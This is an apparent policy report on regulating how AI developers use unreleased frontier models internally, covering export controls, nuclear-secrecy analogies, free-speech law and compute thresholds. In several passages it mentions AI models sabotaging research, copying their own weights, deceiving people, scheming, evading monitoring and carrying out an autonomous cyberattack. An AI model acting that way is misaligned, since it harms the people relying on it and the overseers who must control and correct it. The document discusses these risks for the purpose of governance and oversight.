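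The deemed-export rule addresses the risk that someone will pass secrets to a foreign government. Nationality may be a rough guide to that risk, but not to whether a model will sabotage research or try to copy its own weights. The order set no limits on the tasks staff could give the models and required no tests or monitoring of internal use. Anthropic's later promise to look for security risks and report them is more relevant to these dangers, but it is unclear whether the promise covers problems staff find in a model before release.

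### Whether remote access is an export

Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so lawyers disagreed about whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary customers. The Biden administration had added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule that May.

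The government might instead have meant to control the models' answers. If an answer contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, that answer could itself count as technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help build.

The third and broadest possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that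 BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, though legislators also pass bills to settle doubts.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If sharing object code is not a controlled release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a controlled release.

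On the existing rules, the critics seem to have the better legal argument. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a problem deeper than the wording and doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities. Export controls assume that an item moves from one place to another, but with a hosted model, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology." He sees policymakers shifting from controlling weights, code and hardware to controlling who may use a model and for what. This makes companies the gatekeepers, since they have to check users and look for misuse, and their commercial interests may not match the public's.

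His description of hosted models is right, but export law has long covered more than physical goods. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that it already applies to software, source code and unpublished technical data. The Dutch government likewise treated a virologist's manuscript as an export in 2012. In all these cases, though, the recipient received the information itself, while a Fable customer received only the answers to her questions.

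The distinction between handling the weights and using the model remotely also matters inside the company. An engineer who handles the weights has access to the technology, so a foreign engineer probably needs a licence if the weights are controlled. But many employees may only type requests into an internal version of the product, which puts them in much the same legal position as customers. If remote access is not an export, the deemed-export rule covers only employees who can reach the weights or the code, and misses much of the internal use.

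On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so this dispute, like those over *The Progressive* and the Dutch licence, may end without a higher court's ruling.

### Executive Order 14409 and the stages before release

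Ten days before Lutnick's letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a much milder approach. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers may then volunteer such a model for government review. The government has up to 30 days to examine it before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

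For a developer that takes part, the stages would normally come in this order:

1. The developer trains the model.
2. Its staff begin to use the model internally.
3. The government examines the model for up to 30 days.
4. Trusted partners receive access.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

Internal use therefore begins before the review and can continue during it. The review is timed to when the first partners get access, so a company that keeps a model to itself for a year has no reason to submit it in that time, and one that never releases it may never submit it. A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June, which is more relevant to this early period, directs national security officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology, for example by sharing information and testing jointly. That could help protect weights from theft, but it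 does not limit what the developer does with them.

Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to deal with the government to learn whether its model is covered, and the government helps choose the partners who get early access. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path. He was talking about limiting the "dissemination" of models, so the threat has less force against a company that means to keep its model in-house than against one that plans to release it.

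The government finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework addresses internal use.

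## Proposals to treat AI research like nuclear information

The power that Lutnick used in June 2026 was written for exports, and participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for developers. Some people would rather write new rules for AI, modeled on nuclear law. Their proposals range from keeping research findings secret to placing federal examiners inside AI companies, and some would survive a free-speech challenge more easily than others.

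### A classification scheme for AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, make a detailed legal case for copying the Atomic Energy Act. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They worry that a published training method could help a rival state or a terrorist group build a dangerous model, even if no company releases one.

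The proposal pairs two policies. Under one, "approval regulation", a developer would need the government's permission to train a model, release its weights or let customers use it remotely. Before development began, the developer would have to show that the model would be safe. The proposal cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among its examples, because the commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a licence to run it, and features that prevent accidents. The equivalent features for AI would include keeping a system off outside networks and preventing its weights from getting out.

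Under the second policy, research classification, Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including private research. Publishing that research would carry much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher's introduction is unclear about when secrecy would begin. Agencies would choose what to classify, as they do with ordinary secrets, but researchers would also release their findings once the government had declassified them, which sounds more like "born secret". On the stricter reading, a graduate student who found a faster way to train models would have to wait for an official to declassify it before telling anyone. The Atomic Energy Commission failed to write a workable rule of that kind for a much smaller field.

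Mark and Scher describe how treating AI research like nuclear information would affect publication. Leading developers already keep many of their methods private for commercial reasons, so a ban on publishing would mostly restrict academics and companies that share their work openly. The parts of nuclear law that would most affect internal use are clearances and the need-to-know rule.

Mark and Scher think both policies need a new statute. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency must have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to reject a federal plan to push power companies away from coal. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act,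 which is meant to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged that order before President Trump revoked it, but Mark and Scher consider the Act too risky a basis for restricting models. The June 2026 order suggests that officials may act on doubtful authority anyway, and that a company may settle before a court can rule.

Even with a statute, an agency would struggle to keep up with AI research. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. That is seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from White House review, and they note that rules on military or foreign affairs are already exempt from the comment requirement. But skipping public comment could leave flaws in a rule unnoticed.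 Outside lawyers could point out the problems in the Atomic Energy Commission's draft rule on private research only after the commission published it in 1967.

### Model outputs that may already be secret

Zhang and Henderson argue more narrowly that a model's answer may be Restricted Data under existing law. If a model combined public facts into instructions for a nuclear weapon, much as the government said Morland had done, the answer could be born secret even if the training data contained no secrets. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's outputs.

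They are less sure about the weights. If anyone can download a model and extract nuclear secrets from it, the weights, or the part of them that encodes the secrets, may be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights and its filters block such answers, perhaps only the outputs are born secret. Oddly, this reasoning implies that an internal helpful-only model, which refuses nothing, might count as Restricted Data even when the filtered product on sale does not, and employees without clearances might have no right to use it.

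A developer with no government contract would probably hear from the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary before the department treated its model as secret, because only they can make that decision.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant intended harm or had reason to expect it, as the Act requires, but Zhang and Henderson think this would be easier than it seems. In their reading, Judge Warren largely assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once he found that the article could do harm. Prosecutors could also cite AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risks from their models, such as Anthropic's in October 2024. That would be a poor use of the Act, because it would give companies a reason to stop testing for nuclear risks and talking about them.

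The Atomic Energy Act may also displace state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped to create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Act has no clause preserving state rules, so federal law may already exclusively govern the nuclear part of such a bill.

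They end by doubting their own proposal. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and by their account the government classified his work. They expected trouble as models approached the ability of a physics undergraduate, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has presumably passed that level. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. For a bomb, the obvious later step is getting the fissile material.

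### Testing models in nuclear laboratories

A bill in Congress would have government scientists look for such outputs. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, introduced in the House on 27 July, would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI. The bill is before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

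*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says the bill would have the national laboratories test whether models produce sensitive nuclear information, get around safety measures, deceive people or act unpredictably. Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that developers could also be covered based on the computing power they used in training.

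The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" goes well beyond leaked secrets. As KSL lists them, the incidents include:

- producing Restricted Data, or other help that could lead to an illegal nuclear weapon;
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gaining access to such a system or interfering with it;
- "scheming behavior" relating to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

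The last of these concerns what a model does, which nuclear secrecy law never had to consider.

Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the bill's provisions "common-sense guardrails", but Andrew Caprio, an aide to her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, told the Deseret News, "That's not putting guardrails on it." Caprio's description is more accurate. Developers would have to cooperate with the tests, but the programme would mainly produce a report to Congress within a year, followed by annual updates over seven years. Maloy wants the tests done before public release, so, as with the reviews under Executive Order 14409, a model that stays in-house might never be tested.

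The laboratories are well placed to do this work because a company's own testers usually lack the classification guides needed to judge whether an answer is Restricted Data. But the laboratories could struggle to share what they learn. If a government physicist tells a developer that one of its model's answers is correct, she confirms a secret. Unless some of the developer's staff had clearances, the laboratory could say little more than that the model had failed.

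An earlier Senate bill, described by FedScoop, would also have set up AI testing at the Energy Department, but for safety risks in general. Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer have since published a discussion draft of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This is close to Mark and Scher's approval regulation, but ties the licence to release.

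### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, draws on how governments supervise dangerous facilities but not on secrecy law. It has three parts.

Government agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The scale would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Those are based on something definite, such as the amount of radioactive material in a building or the virus in a freezer. The agencies would have to find an equivalent for AI, and would have only six months to publish the scale.

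Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would check the safeguards while a model was being built. Resident officials do similar work at large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. The plan is the only one of the three proposals designed to put an outsider in the building during internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This is a weaker step, because an auditor hired by the company has more reason to please it than a federal examiner would.

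The document limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of "business decisions". That boundary would be hard to maintain, because letting a model help build its successor is a business decision and also one of the decisions an examiner should care about most.

The third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to independent tests and disclose serious incidents. They could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid a danger or recklessly ignored warnings. The document argues that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can currently shield AI companies when their models fail.

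| Proposal | What it would control | Who would control it | From what moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher: research classification | Publication of sensitive AI research | Agencies authorised by Congress | Before publication |
| Mark and Scher: approval regulation | Training, release of weights, remote access | A licensing agency | Before training |
| ATOMIC Act | Access for testing; no ban on use or release | National laboratories | Before public release, according to its sponsor |
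| November 2026 framework | Safeguards inside the company | Resident federal examiners | While the model is being built |

### How the government lost control of cryptography

Anyone who wants to classify AI research has to explain why that would work better than the attempt to contain cryptography. From the 1950s, American law treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it required the government's permission. This was manageable while the main users were armies and spies. But by the 1970s, banks needed encryption to protect wire transfers, and academics had begun studying it.

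In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Two years later three other researchers published RSA, a practical way to do this. The National Security Agency disliked this work, but it was already in print. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which spread over the internet, and activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It offered strong encryption with a back door that police could open with legal authorisation. Companies, scientists and civil-liberties groups objected, and the administration abandoned it. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on exporting commercial and open-source encryption.

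The limits probably gained the government some time, as Vermeer thinks, but its position was weak. People outside its control had made the important discoveries and wanted to publish them, ordinary computers could run the result, and businesses needed it.

Published AI research has much in common with cryptography research. It comes from many countries, spreads within hours, and is useful to almost everyone in the field. An unreleased model is different because its owner wants to keep the weights private and needs many chips to run it. The history of cryptography is therefore strong evidence against Mark and Scher's proposal to classify research, but it is much less relevant to rules for what a company does with weights it already guards.

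### Code, weights and answers as speech

The cryptography dispute also produced the best-known American rulings on whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on academic expression.

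A federal district court agreed with him in 1996, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. The appeals judges treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. They did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and the ruling does not bind other courts. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do.

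Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, most strongly in a university, because engineers write them in readable text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Model weights can run to trillions of numbers that nobody reads or debates one by one. Because the weights are instructions to a machine, Mark and Scher compare them to object code and expect courts not to protect them.

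The comparison is sensible, but the Bernstein judges left object code outside their ruling without settling its status, so the case gives a government only limited support. Opponents of regulation could also reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, which makes it hard to separate the working parts from the expressive ones. A government would also find it awkward to use Zhang and Henderson's argument in the same case, because if releasing the weights can "communicate" Restricted Data, it is harder to maintain that weights communicate nothing.

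Model outputs have a better claim to First Amendment protection than weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, since it is still human speech, but doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh emphasises listeners' rights, noting that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

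How much the government would have to prove depends on the kind of rule. Mark and Scher's analysis, which assumes that the First Amendment applies, comes out roughly as follows:

| Rule | Likely legal category | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Order against publishing AI research | Classic prior restraint | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Licence to release a model | Administrative prior restraint | Clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and the burden of justifying a refusal |
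| Limit on particular answers, such as bioweapon instructions | Content-based restriction | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Test for dangerous behaviour, such as seeking power | Content-neutral restriction | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |

To get a court order blocking publication, the government must meet the standard set in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher thought in September 2025 that it would struggle to do so, because AI had not yet shown its destructive potential as the atomic bomb had. The incidents of 2026 would give the government more evidence, but it would still have to connect a particular research paper to irreparable damage. Judge Warren accepted such a connection in the hydrogen bomb case, where the weapon was well understood.

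The government has better prospects further down the table. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it bar an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would cover AI help with biological weapons more easily than a model escaping control, which judges may find too abstract. Lower courts have also repeatedly upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. One refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

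Critics could still object that mandatory safety tests might lead developers to retrain their models to pass, and that training can unintentionally change a model in other ways, including its political slant. Mark and Scher answer that the tests would target conduct and that a better understanding of models should reduce the side effects. The second answer depends on future research, but a court would have to judge the tests as they are.

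### Rules on possession and use inside a company

Most of this case law is about people who want to tell the public something, whereas a company that uses a model internally is usually trying to keep it private. A law requiring the company to guard the model's weights, record what its AI agents do, or keep an untested model away from its training code would not stop anyone from publishing anything, so the free-speech claim against it is weaker.

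The free-speech objection does not disappear. Engineers exchange algorithms and ideas at work, and a need-to-know rule would restrict those conversations. Companies could also object that a duty to report forces them to speak. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright ban on development would come close to a classic prior restraint. But that argument holds only if training or running a model counts as expression. It is least convincing for autonomous work, where an agent rewrites code and passes it to another program without a person reading it. Mark and Scher themselves regard human intention as essential to speech.

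A developer may have a better argument based on property rights than on free speech. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff foresaw such a due-process claim from private centrifuge firms. Mark and Scher consider the due-process risk of approval regulation small, as long as the law defines what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. A company that spends heavily on training a model and is then forbidden to use it has a stronger complaint than one that knew the conditions beforehand. A legislature that wants to restrict internal use would therefore be wise to set the conditions before training starts.

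## Which of the claimed differences survive

Even if a limit on internal use survived a free-speech challenge, it could fail in practice if AI models differ from bombs and viruses as much as critics claim. Several of the claimed differences hold for AI research in general, but not for a model that a company runs in its own data centre and shows to no one outside the company.

### Whether the older rules covered only physical things

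This claim is wrong as a description of the law. Nuclear secrecy law and the Dutch export licence controlled information directly, and the July 2026 research policy includes informational risks. Only DNA screening works mainly by withholding a material.

Critics can still argue that controls on information tend to fail, but the failures involved people who wanted to publish, such as Hansen and the cryptographers. The owners of SILEX, by contrast, have accepted secrecy since 2001. The failures are therefore only weak evidence against rules for model weights that a developer already wants to keep private.

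Vermeer's study is the critics' best historical source, but he thinks an approach similar to the nuclear one may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he looks to the governance of genetic engineering. A large unreleased model fits his first description as long as nobody steals or releases the weights.

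### Copying weights and copying ideas

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them easily. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But only a few companies hold the weights of the leading models, and how safe those weights are depends on who is trying to steal them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. Acharya and Delaney had already judged the industry's security probably insufficient against such attackers.

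The newspaper's sources are anonymous, but Anthropic has also acted as if its security needed work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying that it had postponed training its next model from November to January. He mainly wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

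The critics are therefore right that a foreign state might copy a leading model. The theft could also do harm sooner than the theft of a bomb design. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium before it could use what Fuchs passed on, whereas a government with enough AI chips could run stolen weights almost at once. This difference is real, but it is a reason for stricter rules on how companies store weights and who can reach them. The ease of stealing weights is a poor reason for the government to leave their protection to the company.

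Training methods are much harder to contain than weights. An engineer who joins a rival takes her knowledge with her, and other teams may find the same method independently, as the physicists at Livermore worked out a bomb design. Companies do guard these methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

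The methods have also become more important. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on Anthropic's progress since its first Claude model. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. If so, the methods, which are the hardest part of AI to keep secret, are also what most helps a rival catch up.

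Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and weights to steal. But outsiders cannot distil a model that only the developer's staff can query, so internal use exposes a model to less copying of this kind than release does.

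In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. China has embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download, and researchers think this is narrowing the gap, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay matters, so he had some reason to stress how close the competition is. But even a year is much shorter than the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet nuclear test. A rule that works only while nobody else has the same ability would probably stop working within about a year.

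A rule on internal use can work in much less time. Amodei and Patel have suggested waiting periods that start at 60 to 90 days. Officials could complete a check of that length before most foreign developers caught up, although they would have no authority over how those developers used their own models internally.

### Chips as a chokepoint

Each additional bomb requires more fissile material, and a laboratory that buys its DNA must place a new order for each new sequence, so suppliers and inspectors get repeated chances to notice a problem. They get fewer chances with AI chips because the chips are reusable. A company can buy them once and then train and run any number of models on them for years. The seller can check who the customer is but can't know what the customer will build.

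A developer with its own data centre therefore resembles a laboratory with its own benchtop synthesiser, since each has passed the supplier's check and can start its next job without asking anyone. Chip makers could try to copy the lock that the November 2026 DNA policy requires on new synthesisers, but they would find it much harder to detect dangerous uses. Software can compare the sequence sent to a synthesiser with a list of known hazards, whereas the arithmetic sent to a chip looks much the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Chips already in data centres would also lack the lock, as older synthesisers do. A developer that rents its computers still depends on a supplier, but the supplier would have the same trouble telling what the computers were being used for.

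Governments could instead use chips to track internal use without trying to block it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power among uses, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research to make its models more capable, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for other research. The audit would resemble nuclear inspection more than DNA screening, because the auditor would account for a stock the company already has.

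Larsen and Dean would then move computing power away from research on capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. The scheme needs no supplier, so it avoids the objection that no supplier stands between a developer and its model. But it does need an auditor with good access to the company and a workable way to tell capabilities research from other research. If an experiment made a model both more reliable and more capable, a developer could plausibly describe it as safety research.

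Chips are more useful as a chokepoint between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's and considers this a more important advantage than a few months' lead in research. Limits on chip sales can affect how many models a foreign developer trains and runs, but they do little to govern an American developer that already has its chips.

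How long that advantage lasts depends partly on how much computing a dangerous model requires. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 25,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and 2,500 chips would complete 10²⁵ in the same time. Many more organisations could manage the smaller run than the larger one, which is a large industrial project.

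In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov is right about what Anthropic disclosed, but if training keeps getting more efficient, inspectors will eventually have to watch many smaller clusters anyway.

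### Recognising a dangerous model in advance

Every regime needs to define what it covers, and these definitions differ in how early officials can apply them and in what they miss.

| Definition by | Example | When officials can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Restricted Data | As soon as someone describes the work | Covers much harmless work |
| List of agents | The 15 agents in the 2012 and 2014 research policies | Before the experiment | Misses unlisted agents |
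| Sequence | DNA orders of 50 or more nucleotides that match a known hazard | When the order arrives | Misses hazards unlike any known one |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Before training | Misses capable models that took less computing |
| Tested capability | A test of hacking skill | After some training, by running the model | Misses abilities that nobody tests for |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. A developer can estimate from its plans how many operations a model will require, so a rule can apply before anyone has used the model. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that it is becoming a worse one. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

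Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point on the day Kaplan's post appeared. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident uncovered. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). Developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't easily check McCandlish's claim, and he concedes that Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures.

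Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models.

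Anthropic's disclosure, made four days after Sacks spoke, makes his figure look too high for that company, though others may use more. His worry about small developers is reasonable either way. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models, but a lower one will also cover many harmless ones. Limiting the rule to large developers would spare most small firms but miss a dangerous model from one of them.

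OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different early measure, pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Developers can measure the loss before the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

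Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Radar Digital cautions that the testers used different settings for different models, so the exact scores are not fully comparable, but the same pattern appears within one company. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

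Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan argues, according to 机器之心, that a developer can change its training schedule to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this costs the company almost nothing. To get a lower score on capability tests, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor might catch the lie.

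Tests of a finished model therefore give the best evidence of danger, but they come late and may themselves be risky if the model can attack other systems. The bat coronavirus proposal raised the same difficulty in biology.

Officials can list the DNA sequences that make known pathogens dangerous, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI model weights. A workable AI rule would probably need to use compute or loss to decide which training runs deserve early attention, and tests soon after training to decide what staff may do with the model. Kaplan likewise wants to combine several measures, including the model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

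### What a wide secrecy rule would cost

Weapon designs have almost no lawful civilian buyers, so the public loses little when they are kept secret. Nuclear secrecy did most of its economic harm in neighbouring fields, such as reactor engineering and laser fusion. Dangerous AI research is much harder to separate from useful AI research. The same training method might improve models for translating contracts, helping to design drugs and finding flaws in software. Keeping the method secret to prevent cyberattacks would also deprive translators and drug designers of it.

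Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and thinks stopping its development is both undesirable and infeasible. He runs a company that sells AI, but if even a fraction of those benefits are real, the critics are right that a wide ban on sharing AI research would give up far more than a ban on sharing bomb designs.

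But governments can still regulate a technology that has many uses. Laboratories use synthetic DNA for everything from vaccines to basic research, and screening remains affordable because companies hold up only the few orders that look dangerous. An AI rule could limit its costs in a similar way if officials had a narrow test for dangerous models, so this difficulty depends partly on the previous one.

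A limit on internal use also has different drawbacks from a secrecy rule. Customers don't yet have the model, so the immediate loss falls mainly on the developer, which must do without the model's help for a while. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer would lose much less ground to its competitors if every leading company had to wait for the same period. Parrack argues that the United States as a whole has enough of an advantage in computing power to slow down.

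A delay can also harm other people. A company might use an unreleased model to find security flaws in widely used software, and those flaws would go unfixed for longer if its staff had to wait. Officials could reduce this harm by first limiting the riskiest uses, such as letting the model change the company's training code, while still allowing isolated tests and defensive work.

### Rules for grantees and rules for everyone

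The biology rules rest on conditions attached to federal grants. Such conditions would not cover most of the leading AI developers' research, because it is privately funded. This is a good reason not to copy the rules' legal basis, but a statute can bind private parties, as the Atomic Energy Act does.

Lawmakers have already taken this approach to AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check their claims. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require plans for managing the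 risks of internal use and reports on those risks.

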